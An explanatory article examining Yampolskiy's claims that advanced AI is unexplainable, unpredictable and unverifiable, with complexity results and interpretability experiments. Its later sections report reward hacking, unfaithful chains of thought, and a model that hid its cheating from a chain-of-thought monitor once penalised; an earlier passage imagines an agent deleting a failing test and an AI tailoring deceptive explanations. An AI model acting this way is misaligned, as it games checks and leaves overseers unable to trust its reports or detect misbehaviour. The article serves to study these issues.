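# Unexplainability, Unpredictability and Unverifiability of Advanced AI Systems

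## What the three terms mean and where they come from

Unexplainability, unpredictability and unverifiability are three proposed limits on what anyone can know about an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system. An unexplainable system makes some decisions for which no explanation is both fully accurate and understandable. Nobody can reliably foresee the specific actions of an unpredictable system, even if they know its goals. Nobody can establish with certainty that an unverifiable system is perfectly safe, even if it is. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defined the terms in papers he wrote between 2016 and 2019, drawing on much older results in logic and computing.

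Each limit concerns an observer as well as a system. The observer is the person, team, program or other AI that tries to explain, predict or check the system with a certain amount of time, computing power and access.

### Learned weights and written rules

For decades, programmers built AI systems out of explicit rules. In an expert system for loan applications, for example, specialists supplied the conditions for approval, programmers coded them, and anyone could find out why an application was rejected by looking up the rule it failed to meet.

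A neural network contains no such rules. It performs a long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. The first layer takes numbers that represent the input, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. Nobody picks the weights by hand. They start out random, and a training program adjusts them. The program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired output, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. After enough repetitions with different examples, the network performs well. Engineers write the training procedure and choose the data, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights. A large network has billions of them, and printing them all out would produce a long list of numbers with no rule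 in it.

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and then usually train further on examples of good answers and ratings of answer quality. It generates text one fragment at a time, adding each fragment to the input for the next prediction. Developers often have the software choose at random among the more likely fragments, so the same question can get different answers. Many current models also produce a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text before the answer. A chain of thought reads like an explanation, but whether it accurately describes the computation that led to the answer has to be tested empirically.

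Observers differ in how much of this they can see. Someone with black-box access, like most people who use a commercial model, sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the internal activity, meaning the numbers that pass between layers during a run. Many authors also call neural networks "black boxes" in a looser sense, to mean that people cannot make sense of them. In that sense, a network can remain a black box even to an engineer who has all its weights.

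### Specification, proof and testing

Checking a system requires a specification, an exact statement of the property the system should have. For a program that sorts lists, the specification is that the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. Nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for a system to "never act unsafely."

There are two broad ways to check a program against a specification. One is testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. A single wrong output proves that the program is defective, but correct outputs show only that it works on the inputs tested. There can be too many inputs to test them all. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible pairs of inputs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs per second would need about $10^{22}$ years to try every pair.

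A proof avoids this by deriving, from the text of the program and the rules of logic, that the specification holds for every input. Someone or something then has to check the proof. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, calls this checker a verifier, an agent that goes through a proof from the axioms to the conclusion and confirms that each step follows. His examples include single mathematicians, the mathematical community as a whole, proof-checking software and hypothetical superintelligences. He also treats software verification as a special case of proof verification.

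Unlike tests, proofs concern only the program as written and the specification as stated. The code that runs may differ from the program that was proved correct, and the specification may not match what people wanted. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers about bugs in a piece of code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

### The four definitions

Unverifiability came first. Yampolskiy defines it as a fundamental limitation on the verification of mathematical proofs, software, the behaviour of intelligent agents and "all formal systems". The limitation arises because every verifier is fallible and needs another to check it, so more checking can keep raising confidence but never to 100%. He says the idea had long circulated as mathematical folklore, and he wanted to give it an explicit treatment that others could cite. The journal *Physica Scripta* published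 the paper the following year under a different title, *What are the ultimate limits to computational techniques* (2017).

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, May 2019) defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which particular actions an intelligent system will choose in pursuit of its objectives, even if they know its terminal goals, the ends it ultimately pursues. Statistical forecasts that beat chance remain possible, according to Yampolskiy. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had already written in 1960 that learning machines might develop strategies their programmers had not foreseen, and in 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described the future beyond superhuman machines as unknowable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, studied much the same limit under the name "cognitive uncontainability".

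*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019), which appeared three weeks later, defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining "certain decisions" of an intelligent system in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. It defines incomprehensibility as the impossibility, for any human, of completely understanding any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. Yampolskiy intends unexplainability as a limit on what a system can supply and incomprehensibility as a limit on what people can understand.

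As worded, though, the two definitions are hard to distinguish. If "comprehensible" means that some human can completely understand the explanation, they describe the same situation. They differ only if being comprehensible requires less than complete understanding, or if the one who has to understand is another AI, a case Yampolskiy also considers.

| Term | What is impossible | For whom | For which cases |
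|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiability (2016) | Complete certainty that a proof, program or agent is correct | Every verifier, human or machine | All proofs, all software, all intelligent agents, all formal systems |
| Unpredictability (2019) | Precise and consistent foresight of specific actions, with the goals known | People | Any intelligent system in the definition; only smarter-than-human systems in the proof |
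| Unexplainability (2019) | An explanation both 100% accurate and comprehensible | Unspecified in the definition | Certain decisions of an intelligent system |
| Incomprehensibility (2019) | Complete understanding of any 100% accurate explanation | Any human | Certain decisions of an intelligent system |

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) repeats all four definitions and uses them as evidence for its broader conclusion that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy's 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, devotes chapters to them.

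The most useful overview of their standing is *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey that Yampolskiy wrote with Mario Brcic of the University of Zagreb. It sorts more than forty results by the mechanism behind them and records whether each has been proved. The survey lists unverifiability as proven and classes it under deduction, which covers limits on reaching certainty by logical derivation. It puts the unpredictability of superhuman AI under induction, which covers limits on generalising from finite experience, but marks the proof as not rigorous and notes that the meaning of "superhuman" is unclear. It lists unexplainability and incomprehensibility, as Yampolskiy defined them, as not proven. The argument for both treats an explanation as a kind of mathematical proof, and the definitions don't specify what accuracy is measured against. The survey does list as proven a separate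 theorem by the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth, which uses a narrower, formal notion of comprehension. Because Yampolskiy was assessing his own work, the unfavourable assessments are more informative than the favourable one.

### Some decisions or all of them

A great deal hangs on the word "certain" in "certain decisions". Let $d$ stand for a decision of the system and $e$ for a possible explanation of it. The claim in the 2019 definition is

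$$\exists d\;\forall e:\ \neg\big(\text{accurate}(e,d)\wedge \text{comprehensible}(e)\big)$$

or, in words, there is at least one decision that no explanation captures both accurately and comprehensibly. Replacing "there is at least one decision" ($\exists d$) with "for every decision" ($\forall d$) gives a far stronger claim, that no decision can be explained at all. A single well-explained decision refutes the strong claim and does nothing to the weak one. To establish the weak claim, on the other hand, one inexplicable decision is enough, although showing that it is inexplicable means ruling out every possible explanation of it.

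The practical difference is just as large. If the strong claim held, an auditor who asked a bank's AI system for accurate and understandable reasons would fail every time. The weak claim leaves open how common the inexplicable decisions are and whether any of them matter, so she could still succeed every time she asked.

Yampolskiy says explicitly in the body of the paper that he means the weak version. He writes that a program that plays tic-tac-toe is both explainable and comprehensible, and that AI systems can fall anywhere on a spectrum from there to complete unexplainability. But he omits the restriction to certain decisions in his conclusion, where he writes, "A non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable". He also omits it in parts of a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability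 of AI* (2021). There he said of systems sufficiently smarter than us that it is "not possible to explain decisions they do produce", then allowed for exceptions in the same sentence. This is probably conversational shorthand, but a listener who takes it literally will believe something much stronger than the definition.

The definition of unpredictability depends on the word "consistently". An observer who correctly forecasts 999 of a system's 1,000 actions has not predicted it consistently, so the system counts as unpredictable. This makes unpredictability easier to establish than it sounds, and less alarming. Brcic and Yampolskiy raise the open question of how much predictability, short of perfection, would be sufficient.

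Unverifiability applies to every proof and every program, but it rules out only complete certainty, so high confidence is still possible. By the 2016 definition, no program can be verified. Yet Yampolskiy writes in 2020 that an unchanging tic-tac-toe program can be verified from its source code and is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". The two statements are consistent only if "verified" means beyond all possible doubt in the earlier paper and to ordinary engineering standards in the later one.

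### Four senses of "cannot"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noted that people use "impossible" both for what has been mathematically proven impossible from stated axioms and for "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy quotes the remark and says that he seeks the first kind of impossibility. Dividing impossibility into four kinds works better for sorting the arguments about AI.

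In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Henry Rice generalised this in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Faster computers do not remove this limit. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Yampolskiy illustrates the problem with computer code beamed to Earth by aliens. Someone could run it for ten minutes and see nothing wrong, but it might turn lethal in the eleventh. The theorems rule out a method that works on all programs, but it may still be possible to prove something about a particular program.

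In other cases a procedure exists but would take too much time or memory to be feasible, like the exhaustive test of the 64-bit adder. Human limits can also make a procedure infeasible. Yampolskiy mentions a computer-generated proof that is finite but, at 200 terabytes, too long for any person to read. Brcic and Yampolskiy class such limits as intractability and remark that the human-centred ones do not seem well researched or measured. Better methods or faster machines can extend what is feasible, sometimes by a large amount.

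A third possibility is that present tools fail. Nobody has found a method that works, but nobody has shown that none exists. Yudkowsky's "I can't see any way to do that" has this sense, and a good new idea may solve the problem. A single sentence can move from this sense to a stronger one. Yampolskiy notes that a chain of verifiers typically ends with a human, whose internal workings are not verifiable "with our current technology and possibly not verifiable in principle". Only the second half of that quotation concerns impossibility, and Yampolskiy qualifies it with "possibly".

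Finally, an observer may lack access to a model's internals. Two models can give identical answers to every question a customer asks and still differ internally. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the general case, in which different internal states lead to the same outputs and no amount of output data can tell them apart. White-box access removes this obstacle, but the observer may still face one of the others.

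Yampolskiy does not always keep to one sense. He defends incomprehensibility by appealing to Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof, a limit that more time would not remove. He also argues that people will fail in practice to follow some explanations that they could in theory follow given infinite time, which is a limit of feasibility. The regress of verifiers fits none of the four senses well. By that argument, even a short proof that a program checks in under a second is not completely certain, because the checking program might contain a bug.

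## Unexplainability: can an account of a decision be both accurate and understandable?

Yampolskiy argues for unexplainability with the example of a mortgage lender whose AI system uses a neural network to approve or reject each applicant based on a hundred facts. If a rejected applicant asks why, the lender could give her all hundred facts and the network's weights, but she would learn little from them. It could instead name the two facts that counted most, which she could easily understand. According to Yampolskiy, that explanation would not be accurate, because the other 98 facts also contributed, and a network given only the top two might have produced a different decision.

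Real networks use far more than a hundred factors, and he thinks any explanation of their decisions must either simplify and lose accuracy or include everything and amount to a copy of the system. He thinks a more intelligent listener would not help, because a second AI could receive the copy but would then have just as much trouble explaining the decisions.

The argument has four premises:

1. A decision depends on the whole model and the whole input.
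2. A fully accurate explanation keeps everything relevant to the decision.
3. A useful explanation is simpler than the complete model.
4. For some decisions, nothing simpler than the complete model keeps everything relevant.

If all four premises are true, some decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and useful. The loan example supports the first premise, and Yampolskiy defends the fourth with a theorem about data compression. He says little about the second, although most of the disagreement is about what "relevant" means in that premise.

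### What the other 98 facts do

Suppose the lender replaced its network with a simple model that adds up points and approves any total of zero or more. An applicant gets 3 points for her income and 2 for her savings, and loses 0.06 points for each of the other 98 facts. Her total is $5 - 5.88 = -0.88$, so the lender turns her down. Naming only her income and savings would not explain the refusal, since both counted in her favour.

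Suppose instead that each of the other 98 facts can move the total up or down by at most 0.04 points. Together they can take away at most 3.92 points, so anyone with her income and savings gets the loan, whatever the rest of the form contains. As Yampolskiy says, those 98 facts also contributed to her total, but the explanation "You got the loan because of your income and savings" omits nothing that could have changed the decision.

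So whether a short explanation is accurate depends on the model and the applicant. The loan example shows that short explanations can mislead, but Yampolskiy's definition requires a decision for which no understandable explanation is fully accurate.

### The compression argument

To reach this conclusion, he reduces explanation to lossless compression, which lets a computer restore the original file exactly. A model and its input can be written together as one long number. An explanation, like a compressed file, has to be shorter than the original while keeping all the relevant information, but no lossless compression method can shorten every file.

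The proof of this last fact is just counting. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111. The shorter strings are 00, 01, 10, 11, 0, 1 and the empty string, which makes seven. A method that shortened all eight would have to give two of them the same short version, and then nobody could tell which one to restore. At least one string therefore doesn't get shorter. The same holds at any length $n$, because there are $2^n$ strings of that length and only

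$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-1} = 2^n - 1$$

shorter ones. In fact most strings barely compress at all. Only about $2^{n-9}$ strings are at least ten digits shorter than $n$, so no method can save ten digits on more than one string in 512.

The counting argument correctly shows that some strings are incompressible, but it doesn't show that any trained model's decisions, such as those about loans, are among them. Most strings are random noise. English text, photographs and program code are very unusual strings, which is why file compression works on them. Training fits a network to regularities in its data, so one might expect its decisions to be unusual in the same way. Some may not be, but we can't tell from the counting argument.

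It also doesn't follow that a model's individual decisions are hard to explain just because the whole model can't be described briefly. Imagine a network that has memorised a million random coin flips and returns the right one on request. Almost certainly, no description much shorter than a million digits captures everything it does. But if someone asks why it returned "heads" for flip number 4,711, the complete answer is that flip 4,711 was heads, and every other decision it makes is just as easy to explain.

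The biggest problem with Yampolskiy's argument is that a short description isn't necessarily easy to understand. The string 101 may be incompressible, yet anyone can understand it. A compressed file is shorter than the original but much harder for a person to understand. Yampolskiy quotes a paper in which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado point out that the usual measure of compressibility captures how much information a string contains, not how hard it is to understand. But he doesn't apply this point to his own argument.

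He anticipates the reply that an AI could limit itself to decisions known to be explainable. He answers that such a system would not always make the best decision, which could itself be unsafe, so developers should discourage this. That may be right in some cases, but it shows only that explainability can make decisions worse. A bank or a regulator might accept slightly worse predictions in exchange for reasons it can check. If a system can avoid inexplicable decisions by giving up some decision quality, then whether people get explanations is partly up to them.

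### What an explanation leaves out

People who ask for an explanation rarely want the full causal history of an event. A loan applicant, for example, wants to know why the lender refused her loan rather than approving it. A good answer identifies what made the difference between those outcomes and deliberately omits everything that would have been the same either way.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, make this precise. They imagine a journal that lets a machine-learning system accept or reject papers, and an author who asks why it rejected hers. The editor could tell her the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, such as a better motivation and two fewer formulas. Or the editor could say that the system rejects every paper of more than ten pages in a font smaller than 11 points. They call the second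 answer a sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that guarantees the outcome whatever values the other features take. The two-fact explanation in the second loan example was a sufficient reason.

In symbols, let $M$ be the model, $x$ the input and $S$ a set of features. Then $S$ is a sufficient reason for $M(x)$ if

$$\forall x':\ \big(x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \Rightarrow M(x') = M(x).$$

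A claim of this form is either true or false of the model, so it can be 100% accurate even if it is only three words long. But it cannot be complete, in the sense of reporting every step of the computation. The definition of unexplainability doesn't specify whether "accurate" means true or complete. If it means true, then many decisions by many systems have accurate and understandable explanations, and the loan argument fails. If it means complete, unexplainability is very easy to establish for a large network, but the same standard would rule out every explanation anyone has ever given of a car crash or a bankruptcy.

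Defenders of Yampolskiy's position can fairly reply that the omitted part may be exactly what matters for safety. Suppose a coding agent makes a failing program pass its tests by deleting the test that failed, and someone asks why the program passes now. "Because none of the tests fail" is true, understandable and even a sufficient reason, but it leaves out the deletion, which is what she most needs to know. To learn about it, she would have to ask what happened to the tests, and she would only ask that if she already suspected something.

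Yampolskiy adds that an advanced system could choose strategically what to leave out of an explanation. It could tailor a believable lie to what a particular listener can understand, much as adults tell small children that a stork brings babies. After an accident, investigators who have only a convenient account of the system's decision can't find the cause or prevent the next failure.

This is a serious worry, but it differs from the claim about impossibility. A deleted test is simple enough to understand. However, somebody has to select which truths to report, and the listener can't tell from the report alone whether they chose well. An auditor who asks about fifty aspects of a decision is better off than one who asks about two, but there is no general way to know whether the list of questions is long enough.

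### When the listener is the problem

Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensibility starts from the idea that the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it was correct. A chess program that sacrifices its queen could explain the move by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. He reasons that explanations can be arbitrarily long and complicated because proofs can be. He notes that one could convert any neural network into an enormous decision tree of "if" statements. A person could read each line of such a tree without understanding the whole.

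Yampolskiy also argues from limited human ability. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, whereas a machine might hold a trillion. He suggests that any concept that requires an IQ above 250 is out of reach, because nobody has ever scored that high. The IQ figure is weak evidence. IQ scores rank people against each other, and on the usual scale 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, so no test could measure it and nobody knows what a concept that "requires" it would look like. The memory comparison is stronger, but mathematicians with the same memory limits understand proofs hundreds of pages long by writing things down, naming groups of steps and relying on lemmas they have already checked. Yampolskiy's comparison is with unaugmented humans, and it's unclear how much paper, software and colleagues would change it.

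Yampolskiy's most ambitious argument uses Gödel's theorem. He maps each decision of an AI to a mathematical conjecture and each explanation to a proof. Since some true conjectures have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the mapping may not preserve what the decisions are about, but considers it good enough to show that explanation is impossible in some cases.

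The mapping to Gödel's theorem fails because it confuses why a system made a decision with whether the decision was right. A program that turns an input into an output does so in a finite number of steps, and listing those steps proves that it produces that output, however long the list is. Unprovability can arise only when we ask whether the decision was right, since that might depend on an unprovable mathematical truth. But people can explain a decision even when it was wrong. For example, a bank that rejected an applicant because a clerk mistyped her income can explain its mistake completely.

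Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, explains a more careful result, a theorem he first proved in 2006 for logicians. Unlike earlier attempts to derive limits on minds from Gödel and Turing, the theorem does not assume that the minds in question never contradict themselves, which is implausible for people.

His theorem is about a contest between an agent $A$, which can be a person, a group or a machine, and a piece of software $S$. Both try to determine whether given programs eventually stop. $S$ may be wrong as often as it likes, or fail to answer. Roughly, the theorem is:

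> If $A$ can correctly deduce certain facts about the correctness of $S$, then $A$ can also correctly deduce that $S$ lacks $A$'s ability to solve halting problems.

The "certain facts" are demanding. For every program $P$, $A$ must be able to prove whether $S$ gives a wrong answer about $P$. If $S$ gives an answer and there is a proof of what that answer is, $A$ must be able to produce such a proof. $A$ must also be able to prove that whatever $S$ outputs is an attempt to answer the question, and to draw a few simple further inferences. All the proofs must be formal proofs in a system that extends ordinary arithmetic.

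The proof uses a trick like Turing's. From $S$, one can construct a program $S'$ that runs $S$ to predict whether $S'$ will stop, then does the opposite of the prediction. If $S$ never gives a prediction, $S'$ waits forever. Either way, $S$ fails to give the right answer about $S'$. An agent that knows whether $S$ gives a wrong answer, and which answer, can work out what $S'$ does and prove it. So $A$ can solve at least one problem that $S$ cannot.

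The theorem also implies that if $S$ is as good as $A$ at halting problems, then $A$ cannot have the required knowledge of $S$. Charlesworth adds an assumption he credits to Knuth and concludes that no agent can fully comprehend itself in this strict, deductive sense. Yampolskiy cites the theorem in support of incomprehensibility and says that a system that can't comprehend itself presumably can't explain itself.

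That last step goes well beyond what Charlesworth proved. His agent has to be able to prove things about how $S$ behaves on each of infinitely many programs, and the theorem would still hold if the agent failed on only one. The theorem doesn't establish whether the agent can explain a particular output, and it doesn't cover informal understanding or knowledge that is merely very probable. Charlesworth used the word "understand" when he stated the theorem in 2006, but removed it in 2014 for clarity.

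The formal notion of comprehension is far from the everyday one. A child could completely understand a program that answers "it stops" whatever program $P$ it is asked about. But to prove, for every $P$, whether that answer is wrong, an agent would have to prove whether $P$ stops. Turing's result rules that out for any sound system whose theorems a computer can list, so by the theorem's standard no agent working in such a system comprehends this one-line program. The theorem is true and interesting, but it is about deduction, and it gives little reason to think that a person can't understand why a network turned down a loan.

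### Finding a short and true explanation

Even if people accept explanations that are true but incomplete, someone still has to find them, and the mathematical results on this are less encouraging. Barceló and colleagues compared how much computation it takes to answer questions about a single decision for three kinds of model: decision trees (strictly, a slightly broader class of diagrams), perceptrons (which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold), and neural networks with several layers.

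| Question about a decision | Decision trees and similar diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most $k$ features alter the outcome? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee the outcome? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
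| How many ways of filling in the missing features give a yes? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the work grows at a manageable rate as models get bigger. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For a problem in coNP, a computer can quickly check a counterexample instead. #P problems involve counting the solutions, which is probably harder still. For a $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution means solving a hard problem.

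The lender example shows why the multilayer case is so hard. If each of the hundred facts is a yes or no, there are only 4,950 ways to pick two of them. But to confirm by brute force that a given pair guarantees the outcome, one would have to try every combination of the other 98, and there are about $3 \times 10^{29}$ of those. With a perceptron, the same task is easy: one can rank the facts by how much each favoured the outcome and check whether the top $k$ are enough.

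Surprisingly, the table shows that finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder for decision trees, the usual example of an interpretable system, than for perceptrons. In practice one would not need the smallest. The path that an input takes from the root of the tree to its answer is already a sufficient reason, and finding it takes no extra computation, though it may be longer than necessary. Which type of model counts as more interpretable therefore depends on the question, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. They also found some evidence for the common belief that deeper networks are harder to interpret. Under a plausible but unproven assumption, finding the smallest change that alters an outcome is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for similar ones with 6.

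These results concern the worst case. A class of problems counts as hard if some of its members are hard, and the proofs use networks built for the purpose. Barceló and colleagues show, for instance, that a multilayer network can imitate any logic circuit, including those for cryptographic hash functions. These functions scramble a file into a short code, and altering one digit of the file changes about half the code. If a network approved a loan whenever the first digit of such a code was 1, the only known explanation of an approval would be the whole calculation. This is probably the best candidate for an inexplicable decision, and a much better one than the compression argument supplies. But nobody has proved that no simpler explanation exists, and no lender has a reason to train such a network.

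Many interpretability researchers look for circuits, small groups of neurons that account for some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, showed that this search is also computationally hard for multilayer networks. They define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that reproduces the model's output with the rest of the network removed. Finding one below a given size is NP-complete if it has to work for one particular input, and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete if it has to work for all inputs. The search is still hard when restricted to shallow networks. It is also still hard when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest, by any of the standard definitions of "close" that they tried.

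Researchers had already found that a circuit can match the model perfectly on the examples used to find it and then fail on others. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because the search methods in use run quickly and a quick method is unlikely to solve the harder problem of finding a circuit that matches the model on all inputs.

They also found an easier problem that is still worth solving, which is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit. At least one neuron in such a circuit is known to be essential, though others may be superfluous. One can find the circuit by deleting neurons one at a time until deleting the next one would change the output. That neuron is essential to what remains. A popular automated method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues works roughly this way, removing components whose loss makes little difference. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains both why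 the method succeeds and why its results often include unnecessary parts.

It is unclear how much this matters for real models. Some of the hard problems have the same form as logic puzzles that existing software often solves quickly. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes circuits easier to find than in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. The obstacle they describe is the difficulty of finding a short explanation, which may well exist.

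### More than one explanation

A decision can have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose a lender approves anyone with either a high income or valuable collateral, and an applicant has both. High income is a sufficient reason for the approval, and so is valuable collateral. Each reason is true and as short as possible, and neither includes the other. If it were illegal to use one of these criteria, the lender could give only the legal reason and still be telling the truth.

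The same thing happens with explanations of how a network works internally. Take a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. It might check that at least one switch is on and that they are not both on. Or it might check separately for "first on, second off" and "second on, first off". Both procedures always give the same output, so researchers need white-box access to tell them apart. They alter the network's internal activity and see which procedure predicts the result. But more than one explanation can pass this test. Even in small networks, the same proposed algorithm can pass perfectly when researchers match it to one part of the internal activity and again when they match it to another.

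Researchers disagree about how much this matters. If an explanation only has to help people predict or control the system, having two that work equally well is no worse than having one. An investigator who wants to know what caused a decision has a harder problem, because two accounts may pass every available test but describe different mechanisms. Yampolskiy quotes a survey by Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada that raises a related difficulty. Equally accurate models can reach their predictions through slightly different internal processes, so an explanation may change when a developer retrains the system, even if the system's answers stay the same.

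### What researchers can explain in practice

The arguments so far concern what might be impossible. Experiments on language models give some idea of what people can do now, and they support neither extreme.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to trace how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. Individual neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. So the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. Its units, called features, each tend to respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each feature influenced the others and the final answer, removed the weak links, and drew the rest as a diagram called an attribution graph.

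One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin, which suggests that the model worked out the state first instead of simply recalling the pair. To test this, the researchers replaced the activity for Texas in the original model with activity for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the graph captured something real, because a made-up explanation would have been unlikely to predict this change.

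The researchers estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs covered only part of what was going on in the model. The estimate is informal and the team chose the prompts itself, so it is weak evidence of how often the method would work on a random sample of real use. The method didn't explain the model's answers to the other prompts, but that doesn't show those answers are inexplicable.

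Addition is a more troubling example. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph contained two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't what the network had done. The reply probably reflected how people explain addition in the training text.

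Here an outside observer gave an understandable explanation that was better than the system's own. Yampolskiy compares neural networks to people, who are also bad at explaining how they recognise a face and often make up reasons for their choices afterwards. The comparison fits the addition case well, but the decision may still have a good explanation, just as psychologists can still study face recognition even though their subjects can't describe how they do it.

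A chain of thought might explain a decision better, since it could be part of what produces the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once as usual and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured that option or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned this influence.

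On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the team trained models in settings where they could get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

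Both models date from early 2025, and developers have replaced them several times since, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. The design also favours low scores, because a model can use a hint without any reasoning, so the hint doesn't need to appear in the text. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out intermediate steps, more of the relevant computation has to pass through the chain of thought, where people can read it.

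This is why some researchers ask instead whether a chain of thought is monitorable, meaning whether a reader can detect worrying behaviour from it. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since a text can omit most of what happened in the network and still reveal a plan to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the monitored model during training whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. Under too much of this pressure, the model kept cheating but its chain of thought no longer showed it. An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore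 much weaker evidence of good behaviour if the developer has trained the model to produce one.

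## Unpredictability: foreseeing what a system will do

The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, could not predict its next move. Otherwise, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves by playing the moves they predicted. But they knew it would play to win, and they could have bet confidently on the result against an ordinary club player. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses Deep Blue to illustrate how, as a program gets better at something, observers become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their outcome.

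The name comes from Vernor Vinge. Early in his career he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected the attempt, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out the plan of a character much cleverer than himself, although he can easily write that the plan succeeded.

Yudkowsky gives a more everyday example in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He has no idea which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. People usually predict things by working forward from the present one step at a time. The passenger can predict the arrival without knowing the steps, or even the starting point, as long as he knows that his friend wants him to catch his flight, is good enough at planning a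 route, and knows the city.

A forecast of what a system will do can be wrong even when the system's goal is known, if its ability is misjudged. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discussed the Go program AlphaGo after it had won the second game of a match against a top professional. It focused on how AlphaGo's games seemed to look even to human players until the program won them. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that the loss had partly invalidated what he wrote. He had known what AlphaGo was aiming for but had misjudged how good it was.

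Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability concerns the specific actions a system takes to reach its goal, not whether it reaches it. In chess only the result matters, but elsewhere the way a system achieves it often matters too. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and thinks that the great majority of them are unsafe. For example, a driver could reach the airport by driving on the pavement, endangering pedestrians. A forecast of the outcome is therefore reassuring only if it also covers side effects, which requires knowing which ones the driver cares about avoiding.

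### Surprise without randomness

An unpredictable program can differ from a random number generator, as a thought experiment from Arbital shows. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a spectator assigns a probability to every legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from her probabilities. On any given turn, her forecast is the same for both programs, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

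The difference shows when one of them makes a move she gave a 1% probability. If it was Deep Blue, she concludes that it found a better move than the one she thought best, and she becomes more confident that it will win. If it was RandomBlue, she concludes that it happened to select a bad move, and she becomes more confident that it will lose. This could not happen to someone with unlimited computing power, because she could work out how every game would go from her probabilities for each position. The spectator can't, so she knows something about Deep Blue that her move-by-move forecasts leave out. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), where he wrote that the unpredictability of intelligence is "not at all like noise or randomness".

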